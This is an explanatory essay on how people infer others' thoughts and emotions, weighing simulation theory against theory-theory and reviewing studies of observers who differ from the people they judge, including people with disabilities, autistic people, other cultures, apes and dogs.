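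Observers know some true things about how emotions behave. Thornton and Tamir (2017) asked people how likely one emotion is to follow another, and the answers matched well with records of what others had felt from one moment to the next. But people also share mistakes, such as overestimating how long their own bad feelings will last (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). Assistant professors, for instance, expected a refusal of tenure to make them unhappy for longer than it did. An observer who thinks the same way may be right about Arthur's disappointment on stage and wrong about how he feels a month later.

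### Which steps require feelings

Houlihan and colleagues' program has no emotions, yet it can predict much of what people expect Arthur to feel. The second step is arithmetic once the wants and expectations are known. The other two steps require knowledge of what people tend to want, how strongly they want it, and which appraisals go with which emotions. The researchers chose the list of wants, taking the two terms for fairness from an economic theory by Fehr and Schmidt. They used observers' ratings to determine the strengths of the wants and the links between appraisals and emotions.

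An observer who has this knowledge therefore does not need to feel envy to predict it. It is harder to tell whether someone without emotions could have acquired the knowledge, because all the observers had emotions and may have drawn on their own experience of losing or being cheated. Scherer and Meuleman's program is better evidence on this point because its standard was what people reported about their own emotions, so no observer had to imagine being in their place. Those reports still come from beings who feel, but a learner can use them without having feelings itself.

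People's understanding of a feeling can also improve without their sharing it more. *Transparent masks reduce the negative impact of opaque masks* found that clear face masks helped viewers understand a wearer's emotions but did not help them share those emotions. This is only weak evidence that observers don't need emotions of their own to recognize them in others, since the viewers may have shared the feeling to some extent and had presumably felt similar things before. People who have never felt pain or never been able to move their faces provide a more direct test.

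An observer's own feelings may help most with the first step, working out what is at stake when nobody has listed it. The rules of *Golden Balls* define every possible result, but Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant features of most real social situations are harder to identify. If a man goes quiet at dinner after his sister mentions her promotion, an observer has to realise that he might be comparing himself with her before any of the calculations can start. Someone who has envied a brother or sister may think of this at once. An observer without emotions would have to learn some other way that siblings compare themselves and that news of a promotion can prompt this.

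## Using one's own mind as a model of another's

An observer could try to understand why the man at dinner went quiet by imagining sitting in his chair and hearing the sister's news. Simulation theory is the view that people understand others mainly this way, by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), the philosopher Robert Gordon traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith. Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern version in separate papers in 1986. Alvin Goldman began defending it in 1989 and wrote the fullest account in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*.

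Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain how the procedure would work before they argue against it. Normally, a person's beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, and the body carries out the decision that comes out. To predict what someone else will do, an observer would:

1. Feed the system pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's.
2. Let it reach a decision without acting on it, which Gordon calls running the system off-line.
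3. Attribute that decision to the other person.

Suppose Dana and Tom are in a pub at a quarter to ten. Tom thinks the last train leaves at ten, but Dana knows it leaves at eleven. To predict whether Tom will stay for another drink, she pretends to believe that the train leaves at ten and to want to get home. She finds herself deciding to leave, so she predicts that Tom will leave. She does not need a rule about how people with a train to catch behave, because her own mind already works that way.

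Simulation theorists disagree about the last step. Goldman thinks Dana has to look inward, recognise what kind of mental state she has produced, and then attribute it to Tom. Gordon thinks she doesn't need to look inward. To find out what Tom believes about the train, she imagines being Tom and asks when it leaves. She then takes the answer she gives in that role, "ten o'clock", to be what Tom believes.

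Observers can also use the procedure to explain an action. Stich and Nichols describe a stranger who walks up to a restaurant table and starts speaking in a foreign language. The diners could try out pairs of beliefs and desires until one produces a decision to do the same. The stranger may have a question and think the diners speak only that language, or may want to impress them or make them laugh. This is like inverse planning with the observer's own decision-making system as the planner, and it too usually leaves several possible explanations. Goldman thinks people then assume the stranger is psychologically like them and choose the beliefs that would be most natural for themselves, in which case the observer's own mind supplies both the likelihood and much of the prior.

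### The rival view: knowledge about minds

Davies (1994) remarks that simulation theorists are united mainly by their opposition to theory-theory, the view that people understand others by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. People may use this knowledge without being aware of it, much as they use the grammar of their language. For example, they might know that someone who wants something, and believes that a certain action will get it, will normally decide to take that action. Dana could use this principle to infer that Tom will leave, without pretending anything.

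Stich and Nichols compare the two views to two ways of predicting how a new plane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from a textbook on aerodynamics, or put a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watch. Simulation theorists add that nobody has to build a model of another person's mind, because each person already has a working human mind to use as one.

Simulation depends more on resemblance than theory does. A wind tunnel test is useful only if the model is like the plane, but an engineer can use a textbook to predict how the plane will fly without building a model. Theory-theorists disagree about where people get their knowledge of minds. Some think children form and test hypotheses like scientists, while others think much of the knowledge is innate.

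Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend on what he knows about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people have a human mind of their own to simulate with, whereas they have nothing in their heads that works like a bridge. When the simulator and the simulated work alike, the process itself can produce the answer. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must then assume that other people are similar, which is already a small theory. One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a method can depend on a fact without its user knowing that fact.

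I find that answer convincing when the two people are alike. But if Tom has taken a strong sedative, Dana needs to know what the drug does, and she can't learn that by simulating him with her own sober mind. Heal accepts this and limits simulation to reasoning, such as getting from a belief and a desire to a decision. She leaves the effects of drugs and other brute causes to theory.

### Egocentric mistakes

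If Dana fails to set aside what she knows about the train when she simulates Tom, she will wrongly predict that he is going to stay. Simulation theorists therefore expect people to attribute their own knowledge and preferences to others too often. People do make this mistake, and psychologists call one form of it the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know.

Keysar and colleagues (2000) found, using the director task, that adults sometimes interpret a speaker's words using information the speaker lacks. A participant sits on one side of a set of shelves and moves objects as a "director" on the other side asks. Some compartments have a back, so the director cannot see into them. In a typical trial, there are three candles of different sizes, and the smallest is in one of these compartments. When the director asks for the small candle, he must mean the middle-sized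 one, the smaller of the two he can see. Eye tracking showed that participants often considered the hidden candle, and they sometimes reached for it, although they had all the information they needed to rule it out.

These errors fit simulation theory, but they can also be explained without it. The hidden candle is the best match for the words "small candle", so a listener might look at it before thinking about the director's mind. Stich and Nichols also point out that a child with an incomplete theory of mind might assume that everyone believes what is true. Such a child would make egocentric errors without simulating anybody.

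### Mistakes that simulation does not explain

Other errors are harder for simulation theorists to explain. In *Against simulation* (2005), the psychologist Rebecca Saxe begins with an inner tube sliding down a spiral waterslide. Many people, when asked where it will go after it leaves the slide, draw a path that keeps curving. If they had used a scale model, their mistakes would have scattered around the right answer, but they all go in one direction, which suggests that people are applying a mistaken theory of motion. Saxe argues that people make this kind of mistake about minds too.

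One of her examples is an experiment by Ruffman with a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. A child and an adult both see the experimenter move a hidden bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know the colour, and one who failed to set aside their own knowledge would say that the adult thinks it is green. Overwhelmingly, children said that the adult thinks it is red, and none said yellow. They seem to follow a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

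Stich and Nichols describe a similar result. A child and another person look into a box and see only chocolate nuts. The experimenter moves one nut into a bag where the other person can't see it, but tells that person about the move. Six-year-olds generally realised the other person could work out what was in the bag. Most four-year-olds said the other person did not know, although they could draw the same inference themselves when they had not seen the move. Since their own reasoning worked, applying it to the other person should have given the right answer.

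Adults can also underestimate how well others reason. In a study by Kruger and Gilovich, husbands and wives rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and predicted how their spouse would answer. Both claimed about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected even more of this bias. On other questions, people expect too much of human reasoning, and Saxe thinks this is why Milgram's experiments on obedience still shock people. If observers could accurately simulate the participants, the results would not surprise them.

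The usual reply is that the simulation works but starts from the wrong inputs, because reading about an experiment is very different from being in one. Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, tried to rule this out using an effect Ellen Langer had found in an office football pool. People who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it back, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96. Nichols and colleagues ran a similar lottery with 30 people and got average prices of $6.29 and $1.60. They then showed 77 observers a film of someone who either chose a ticket or was given one, and asked what price that person would set.

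The observers did not predict the effect. On average they guessed $7.82 for the person who had chosen and $9.37 for the person who had not. After the researchers discarded guesses above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, which were in the right order but not reliably different. Nichols and colleagues argue that simulation should have worked, because the observers had minds like the ticket-holders' and had seen everything relevant. But with fewer than 40 observers in each group and such scattered guesses, the study could have missed a modest difference.

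Simulationists can also say that watching someone pick a ticket doesn't produce the feeling of having picked it. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* cites research by George Loewenstein and others in which people could not project themselves accurately into other people's situations, or even their own future ones. For example, people underestimate the price they will ask for a coffee mug once they own it. If that is the explanation, having a mind just like the other person's is little help to an observer who cannot get it into the right state.

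Saxe answers that simulationists must explain why the inputs are wrong in one particular way. I think this objection is strong for the bead experiment, since neither the child's knowledge nor the adult's would lead anyone to say "red". *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* replies to several examples of both the children's and the adults' errors, and concludes that simulation theory can account for them.

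Most researchers now accept a mixture of the two views. Goldman allows that people may first simulate what they would do themselves, then correct the result using what they know about the other person. Saxe thinks a theory of mind may set up the simulation and supply its inputs. Nichols and Stich later suggested that people simulate where their predictions are accurate and use other methods where they are not. Saxe disagrees, arguing that a theory with a few mistakes will still be right most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that both methods probably matter, but that the evidence does not yet show how much each contributes.

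One task in the ticket experiment is a good candidate for simulation. The same observers predicted which of 15 sentences the person on film would call grammatical, and were right 84 per cent of the time. The psychologist Paul Harris had proposed that people make such predictions by asking whether a sentence sounds right to them, and Nichols and colleagues find this plausible. But people learn English, so even here some of the similarity that makes simulation work comes from learning.

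### What mirror neurons do and do not show

Around 1990, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma was recording from single neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques, a region involved in planning movement. Some of these neurons fired when a monkey grasped an object with either hand, so they seemed to respond more to the aim of the action than to the exact movement. Between trials, the team noticed that some of them also fired when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter pick something up. Neurons that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it became known as mirror neurons, and researchers later found more of them in the parietal cortex of macaques.

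Much of the evidence in humans comes from brain scans, which show the activity of whole regions. Wicker and colleagues (2003) had people watch films of disgusted faces and then inhale foul smells. The same region, the left anterior insula, responded to both. That fits the idea that people recognise disgust by having a trace of it themselves, but the region contains many neurons, and different ones might have responded to the faces and the smells.

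Gallese and Goldman suggested in 1998 that mirror neurons might be the mechanism for simulation, and might even help explain how people attribute goals, intentions and beliefs. The claim about beliefs is the hardest to support. Saxe cites a finding that mirror neurons respond differently when someone reaches for an object behind a screen and when someone mimes the same reach with nothing there. She proposes a variation in which the experimenter sees an apple on a table before a screen blocks the view. Someone then removes the apple while only the monkey is watching, and the experimenter reaches for it. A neuron that represented the experimenter's reason for reaching should still fire, because the experimenter believes the apple is there. Saxe also notes that the human brain regions most involved in thinking about beliefs are outside the mirror system.

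Even for simple actions, the recordings, which are not in doubt, do not establish that mirroring produces understanding. An observer might first work out what someone intends, and the mirror neurons might then help to predict the next movement. A good test would be to disrupt the neurons and see whether understanding suffers. The 2017 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody had done this in monkeys and that the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive. Goldman regards emotions as the stronger case, partly because some patients who have lost a feeling also have trouble recognising it in faces.

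### Yudkowsky's argument from complexity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argues that people could not predict one another without something like simulation. He calls it empathic inference in *Humans in Funny Suits*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. His argument has three steps:

1. A human brain is too complex for people to work out from scratch within a human lifetime.
2. People predict one another anyway, more or less.
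3. They must therefore do it by making a similar brain, their own, behave like the other person's.

Yudkowsky concludes that people cannot understand a mind with very different emotions by using their own as a model, because they cannot make their brains feel what it feels. An alien with no sense of humour would have the same trouble with a Marx Brothers film.

The first step is plausible if it means understanding how a brain works, but predicting what a person will do often takes much less. Dana can predict that Tom will leave for his train without knowing anything about neurons. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can build a computer model that predicts people as well as people do. Since then, the programs for dots in mazes and players in *Golden Balls* have come close to observers' judgments, so a program can match some of those judgments without modelling most of what goes on in a brain.

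People predict one another, as the second step requires, but often not very well. They can barely tell lies from truths, and they miss most of what a stranger is thinking during a conversation. This inaccuracy weakens the case that they must be running something close to a copy of the other person's mind.

The third step leaves out other possible sources of knowledge about human minds. Evolution may have supplied some expectations about how people behave, and children hear years of stories, explanations and corrections from adults. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution favoured simulation because the only minds our ancestors had to model in detail were much like their own. That is a reasonable guess, especially since reusing a decision-making system may be easier for evolution than building a separate body of knowledge. But it makes simulation likely rather than unavoidable. The children who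 said "red" were apparently using at least one rule that did not come from consulting their own minds.

Yudkowsky also relies on the claim that people in every known culture show the basic emotions with the same facial expressions. The evidence that Barrett and colleagues reviewed does not support a claim that strong. His argument would still work without it, because people could have similar emotions and show them differently.

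The limit in the first step applies to human investigators. In *Sympathetic Minds*, a later essay, Yudkowsky says that people who studied brains as they study gravity or cars would not think of good hypotheses within their lifetimes. But he calls empathy "a human way of predicting other minds" and denies that it is the only possible one. An AI could build a separate model of a person, with algorithms different from its own, and treat it like any other hypothesis. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports the resemblance claim, but he rejects the necessity claim. He does not show that an AI could find a good enough model, which depends on how far a stronger reasoner could escape the limit.

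### One's own preferences as evidence

People can also learn about others from themselves without simulating anyone. Suppose Dana likes liquorice and wonders whether a new colleague does. Her own taste is evidence of how common the taste is, because she belongs to the population she is asking about. She could get the same information from a slip of paper with another person's answer on it. This differs from predicting Tom's decision, where she uses her own mind to compute what he will do.

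The two uses depend on different kinds of resemblance. To simulate Tom's thinking with her own mind, Dana needs to reason as he does, but she doesn't have to share his preferences, since she can pretend to have them. If she instead uses herself as a data point, she has to be a fairly typical member of the group, but it doesn't matter how her mind produced the answer.

Psychologists long treated generalising from oneself to others as a mistake, which they called the false consensus effect. Katz and Allport noticed in 1931 that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam also expected more cheating from others. According to *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994), Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people are right to count their own choice as a sample of one. Dawes (1999) complains that even some psychology professors don't see that a single observation can be evidence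 of how common something is.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose Dana starts with a uniform prior, so she considers every possible share of liquorice-lovers, from none to everyone, equally likely. Her expected share is then 1/2. If the true share is s, the chance that a randomly chosen person likes liquorice is also s. When Dana counts her own liking as such a draw, each possible share gets a weight proportional to s, and the new expected share is:

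∫s² ds ÷ ∫s ds = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With more people, the same reasoning gives a simple formula:

expected share = (number who like it + 1) ÷ (number of people + 2)

If Dana has asked ten other people and five of them like liquorice, her estimate without her own answer is 6/12, or 0.50. Adding her own answer makes it 7/13, or about 0.54. If she has asked a hundred people and fifty like it, her estimate without her own answer is still 0.50, and adding her answer raises it only to about 0.505.

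People give their own answer too much weight when estimating how others will answer. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, and what percentage of adults would agree. For every statement, students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than those who did not, although the difference was statistically reliable for only 19. Some of this is sensible, since most people are in the majority on most questions. But students relied on their own answers more than this justifies, since they overestimated agreement more on the statements they agreed with themselves (the average correlation was 0.16). Warning students about the bias, telling them the true percentage after each estimate, or doing both did not reliably reduce it. In another experiment, people still relied too much on their own answer after learning that 20 randomly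 chosen others had all given the same response.

An observer from outside the population has no answer of its own to count, which is a large loss if it knows nothing else about people. With a uniform prior, counting one's own answer reduces the average squared error of the estimate by a third. But the outsider can get the same reduction by asking one randomly chosen person. After ten people, one more answer reduces the error by about 8 per cent, and after a hundred by about 1 per cent. An outsider with plenty of data about people's tastes is therefore hardly worse off than a member of the population, and may do better than a member who gives their own taste too much weight.

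Members of the population still have an advantage on questions nobody has collected answers to. They can imagine the situation and get an answer at once, although it may be wrong.

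## What happens when observer and observed are built differently

If people read others by using their own minds and bodies as models, someone who lacks a part that most people have should struggle to understand them when that part is involved. A person born without arms, for example, should find it hard to recognise what others are doing with theirs. Several research groups have tested people like this, and others have compared observers and observed who differ in how they move, where they grew up or which species they belong to.

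### Movements the observer cannot make

Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that people understand an action immediately because mirror neurons convert the sight of a movement into the observer's own commands for making it, and the observer already knows what those commands are for. People born without arms have never been able to learn the commands for waving or playing the violin.

In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared 27 people who had typical arms with eight who were born without arms or with only small parts of them. Five of the eight had already taken part in the pair's 2016 study. An actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar and cutting with scissors, without objects. Participants saw a third of a second of each mime, then longer and longer versions, and tried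 each time to name the action. Both groups needed to see a little under a second on average. The eight needed slightly less than the others, and the data favoured, by about six to one, the view that they were at least as good at the task.

The same people did worse when the cues were sparser. They watched 40 five-second point-light films of an actor, each with only 12 dots. Viewers needed to see the arms to recognise the action in half of the films, such as fishing, but not in the other half, such as walking backwards. Viewers with typical arms named a median of 14 of the 20 arm actions and 17 of the 20 others. The seven people who lacked arms but had legs named a median of 10 and 18. The eighth person, who also lacked legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. The actions themselves were not the problem, since nearly everyone could name all 20 arm actions in ordinary video.

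In 2016, Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that three of their five participants had trouble with the arm actions in the dot films. They took the two who did not as proof that vision alone is enough, even for very poor displays. They changed their view when the larger group showed a clear disadvantage. They now think people normally recognise a familiar action by matching it to a stored visual description. When that fails, imitating the movement internally may keep it in memory longer, giving the viewer more time to work out what it is. People born without arms are also worse at remembering hand postures for even a few seconds, which fits this explanation.

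Having arms therefore seems to help when an action is hard to make out. But people who had never made most of these movements still named half of the arm actions from a few dots, without a list of answers to choose from, so they had learned a great deal by watching.

Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, asked the same question about faces. They tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that severely or completely paralyses the face from birth, and 25 highly educated young adults without it. The five tasks were meant to be hard. In two of them, people named an expression shown for 150 milliseconds or one second. The others used videos of faint and strong expressions, photographs of the eye region, and videos of genuine and forced smiles.

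The researchers base their argument on two of the 11, who performed normally on all five tasks. If people had to imitate an expression to recognise it efficiently, nobody with a paralysed face should have performed this well. These two could make only a few tiny facial movements, which were much the same whichever expression they attempted, and other people could not tell the attempts apart. They also tended to confuse the same expressions as the comparison group.

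Two out of 11 is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion than it may seem, because the standard was strict. To count as normal on a task, a person had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average, and about one in five ordinary people would score lower than that. If the tasks were unrelated, only a third of ordinary people, or three or four out of 11, would pass all five. The true share is probably higher, because people who are good at one such task tend to be good at the others, so the paralysis could still cause a modest disadvantage.

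The other nine people's results are hard to interpret. Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and visual perception as well as the face. Seven of the nine did just as badly, or worse, at recognising whose face they were seeing or what emotion they heard in a voice. Their difficulty with expressions may have come from those other problems, and the study was too small to separate the causes.

Most of the tasks also measure agreement more than accuracy, because the correct answer was the expression an actor posed or the word the test's developers chose. The smile task is a better test because its correct answer depends on whether the people in the videos were amused.

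### Pain the observer has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, asked 12 of them to judge other people's pain. When the researchers described painful situations in words, the 12 gave much the same ratings as people who can feel pain. They also judged pain from facial expressions about as well. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower ratings and differed more from one another.

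People who cannot feel pain can still learn from others that a burn hurts, and they can learn what a pained face looks like by seeing it in context. An accident that nobody has described to them is harder, because they have to infer the feeling from the event themselves. This is the kind of inference from situation to emotion where an observer's own feelings seemed most likely to help. The comparison is still with other viewers' ratings rather than with what the victims felt, so it shows only disagreement, though the viewers who could feel pain were probably nearer the truth.

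Among the 12, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire also tended to attribute more pain to others. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues suggest that a person who has never felt pain may underestimate other people's pain unless they are empathetic enough to make up for the missing experience.

In *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of people born unable to feel pain while they looked at pictures of injuries and pained faces. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of another's, showed normal activity. Researchers often take this activity as a sign that observers are reliving their own pain. These observers had no pain to relive, so the activity must sometimes have another cause, such as a general reaction to something unpleasant.

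That possibility also limits what we can conclude about simulation from the study. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that people who lack one kind of experience can often use another in its place. A person without arms has seen other people use their hands, and could simulate a movement visually. A person who has never felt pain has presumably been frightened, tired or nauseous, and could use those feelings as a rough substitute. Studies of people who lack a single ability can show that a particular kind of simulation is unnecessary, but not that people need no simulation at all.

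Ostarek and Bottini's main example is blindness. People born blind judge the similarity of verbs such as "sparkle" and "stare" much as sighted people do, perhaps because light can flicker or blaze in ways that resemble changes in sound. Colour has no such counterpart in the other senses, and in one study people born blind did not seem to know what colour animals usually are. Listening to sighted people would not have helped much, because their talk is a poor guide to these colours. Observers who depend on what others tell them may therefore miss facts that everyone else finds too obvious to mention.

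### Autistic and non-autistic people reading each other

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and interact. Psychologists have long explained it partly as a deficit in mindreading. Some of their evidence comes from the animated triangles task, in which autistic people's descriptions tend to fit the designers' intentions less well. *The social self* cites a review that could not confirm the general claim that autistic people are uniquely impaired on such tests.

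In 2012, Damian Milton proposed a different explanation, the double empathy hypothesis. It holds that autistic and non-autistic people experience the world differently, so each group has trouble understanding the other. López (2022), in *Commentary on Autism and the double‐empathy problem*, calls applying the hypothesis to autistic people's mental health timely and welcome. If the hypothesis is right, standard tests miss the trouble non-autistic people have understanding autistic people, because the people who write and act in the tests are usually not autistic, as *Recent Advances and New Directions in Measuring Theory of Mind* points out.

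The hypothesis is a version of the resemblance claim. In its simplest form, it predicts that autistic and non-autistic people will each read members of their own group best. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) reports a survey in which both groups rated themselves as better at reading their own group.

*Interaction Takes Two* (2016) was the first direct test with moving triangles. Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic people make clips, such as one triangle surprising the other, and then interpret clips made by both groups. Non-autistic viewers understood clips by non-autistic people better than clips by autistic people. Autistic viewers did no better with their own group's clips, so the prediction that people would understand their own group better held only for non-autistic viewers.

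Edey and colleagues thought the reason might be how people move. The autistic participants' clips had more jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so the triangles sped up and slowed down more abruptly. Perhaps viewers understand a triangle best when it moves as they would have moved it themselves. If so, autistic viewers might have gained nothing from their own group's clips because autistic people varied so much in how they moved.

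Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, tested this idea in the general population. Fifty-one people made clips on a touchscreen to show mocking, seducing, surprising, following or fighting. Another 37 people rated how well each of these five words fitted a selection of the clips, then made their own clips. A viewer's accuracy was the rating for the word the maker had meant to show, minus the average rating for the other four.

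Viewers were only slightly more accurate when a clip's jerk was closer to that of their own clip for the same word. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in jerk lowered accuracy by 0.38 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.72. By comparison, accuracy differed by about 2.5 points between clips of mental interactions and clips of following or fighting. The effect of similarity came mostly from one word, "mocking".

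### A mismatch in Britain but not in Japan

Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) repeated Edey's comparison in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan. About half the adults in each country were autistic. They used six words, three for mental interactions (arguing, surprising, teasing) and three for simpler ones (following, searching, dancing). Everyone made a clip for each word and, a few months later, rated 144 clips by people from all four groups on scales from 0 to 100.

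In Britain, non-autistic viewers scored about 7 points lower on mental-state clips made by autistic people than on those made by non-autistic people. This difference was uncertain, but across all the clips it was 8.6 points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 15.6. As in Edey's study, autistic viewers showed no advantage with clips made by their own group. The two groups did about equally well with each other's clips.

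Schuster and colleagues see these results as support for a two-way difficulty, but a simpler possible explanation is that some of the British autistic participants made clips that were hard for anyone to read. The British autistic viewers also scored about 4 points lower on autistic people's clips, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The data do not clearly show that the two groups of viewers reacted differently to the two kinds of clip. The British autistic participants' clips had no more jerk on average than those of non-autistic people, but they varied more from maker to maker.

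None of this appeared in Japan, where non-autistic viewers did equally well with clips by either group and similarity of jerk made no difference to anyone's accuracy. Japanese autistic viewers were more accurate than both British groups, by about 8 and 14 points on the mental-state clips. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that Japanese autistic people may be more motivated to move as others do, or may be unusually practised at seeing characters in objects because of anime and mascots. They had not predicted this advantage, so another study needs to confirm it. But if a difference in neurological development always caused misunderstanding, the Japanese participants should have shown it too.

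Researchers have also tested the double empathy hypothesis with a version of the game "telephone", in which each person in a chain retells a story to the next. In a 2020 study of 72 people, chains of only autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster. This finding became one of the best-known results in favour of the hypothesis.

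Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three universities in Britain and the United States, using one fictional and one factual passage. This time, the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model in which the type of chain made no difference, by about 8 to 1 for the fictional passage and 125 to 1 for the factual one. Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, had 310 people, apparently almost all the same volunteers, pass on how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The mixed chains again lost no more information than the others.

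Crompton and colleagues suggest that their participants varied so much in other ways, such as age and ethnicity, that this hid any effect of autism. That is possible, but an effect so easily hidden cannot be very large. The autistic chains also showed no sign of a serious deficit, although they lost details of the fictional passage slightly faster than the non-autistic ones. But retelling a story to someone who can interrupt is rather different from guessing a stranger's thoughts from a few cues, so the chains are better evidence about communication than about mindreading.

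### Reading people from other cultures

People from different cultures have the same kind of body and, presumably, mostly the same emotions and ways of planning, so comparing them shows how much learning matters when the architecture is the same. In *Accurate Judgments of Intention from Motion Cues Alone* (2005), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues used displays of moving shapes. People had controlled the shapes with intentions such as chasing, courting or guarding, so each display had a correct answer. German adults and Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in Amazonian Ecuador, both identified the intentions well above chance.

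Shared culture is a hard way to explain the result, because the two groups had so little culture in common. They may have inherited similar expectations about how intentions look in movement. But children, dogs and chickens chase one another in both Germany and Ecuador, so the two groups could also have learned the same patterns separately.

Culture affects how accurately people read emotions. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition*, combined 97 studies, most of which used posed expressions. People recognised emotions better than chance across cultures, but were about 9 percentage points more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

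Minorities were also better at judging the majority than the majority was at judging them. Experience can explain this difference, because members of a minority usually see far more of the majority than the majority sees of them. Resemblance cannot, since the two groups are equally different from each other whichever one is judging. The same imbalance in experience may help explain why British autistic viewers had no advantage with autistic people's clips, since most of the people they have met are not autistic.

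### Reading other species

Apes are the animals most like people, and even people who have never spent time with them can understand some of their gestures. In *Towards a great ape dictionary*, Graham and Hobaiter (2023) analysed the answers of 5,656 volunteers who had never worked with primates. Each watched 20 short videos of chimpanzees and bonobos making one of ten common gestures, such as a loud, exaggerated scratch that means "groom me", and chose between four possible meanings. The researchers had already worked out what each gesture meant by identifying which response from another ape made the gesturing ape stop.

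Volunteers who saw only the video were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who also read a line about the situation were right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Someone who knew 36 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 52 per cent. The volunteers did well for people with no training, although a drawing helped them spot each gesture and food visible in some videos gave away part of the answer.

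This is some of the better evidence that resemblance helps, since experience of apes cannot be the explanation. Graham and Hobaiter leave open how it helps. People may have inherited an understanding of the gestures from an ancestor they share with chimpanzees and bonobos. Or they may work out the meanings because their bodies and social goals are similar to those of apes, or because many gestures look like the action the ape wants. An observer built differently could also use that last clue if it knew which actions apes ask of one another.

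Dogs are less like people, but many people know them well. In *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012) showed short videos of dogs to 2,163 people and asked whether each dog was happy, fearful, angry, sad or neutral. A panel of professionals had already classed the dogs as happy or fearful.

| Observer's experience | Happy dogs seen as happy | Fearful dogs seen as fearful | Fearful dogs seen as happy |
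|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 90% | 35% | 17% |
| Has owned a dog | 93% | 60% | 10% |
| Under ten years' professional work | 91% | 72% | 6% |
| Ten or more years' professional work | 90% | 72% | 4% |

Nearly everyone could see when a dog was happy, but recognising fear took experience. More experienced observers also reported using more parts of the dog's body, especially the ears. People cannot learn this from their own bodies, because human ears do not flatten in fear. The pattern remained when the researchers left out everyone who had read about dogs' body language or had it explained to them, so much of the learning seems to come from contact with dogs. However, dog professionals set the standard for correct answers, and they may share some errors in how they classify dogs' emotions.

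In *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019) showed 89 adults photographs of dogs, chimpanzees and people. They had a more independent standard for the animals' emotions because they knew what had been happening when each animal was photographed, such as play or a threat. Non-Muslim adults raised in Europe recognised dogs' emotions better than Muslim adults raised in countries where dogs seldom live as part of the family, including those who had since moved to Europe. Owning a dog made no clear difference. The groups did equally well with chimpanzees, but the non-Muslim Europeans were also better at reading the human faces, all of which were white. They may therefore have done better partly because they were more used to the kind of picture in the test.

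Some of people's ability to read dogs seems to need little learning. Five- and six-year-olds in the same study recognised anger in dogs as easily as in humans, whether or not they had grown up around dogs. They were worse at recognising it in chimpanzees, which are much closer relatives of humans. In *Humans Process Dog and Human Facial Affect in Similar Ways*, people were more sensitive to emotions in human faces than in dogs' faces, and owning a dog did not reduce the gap.

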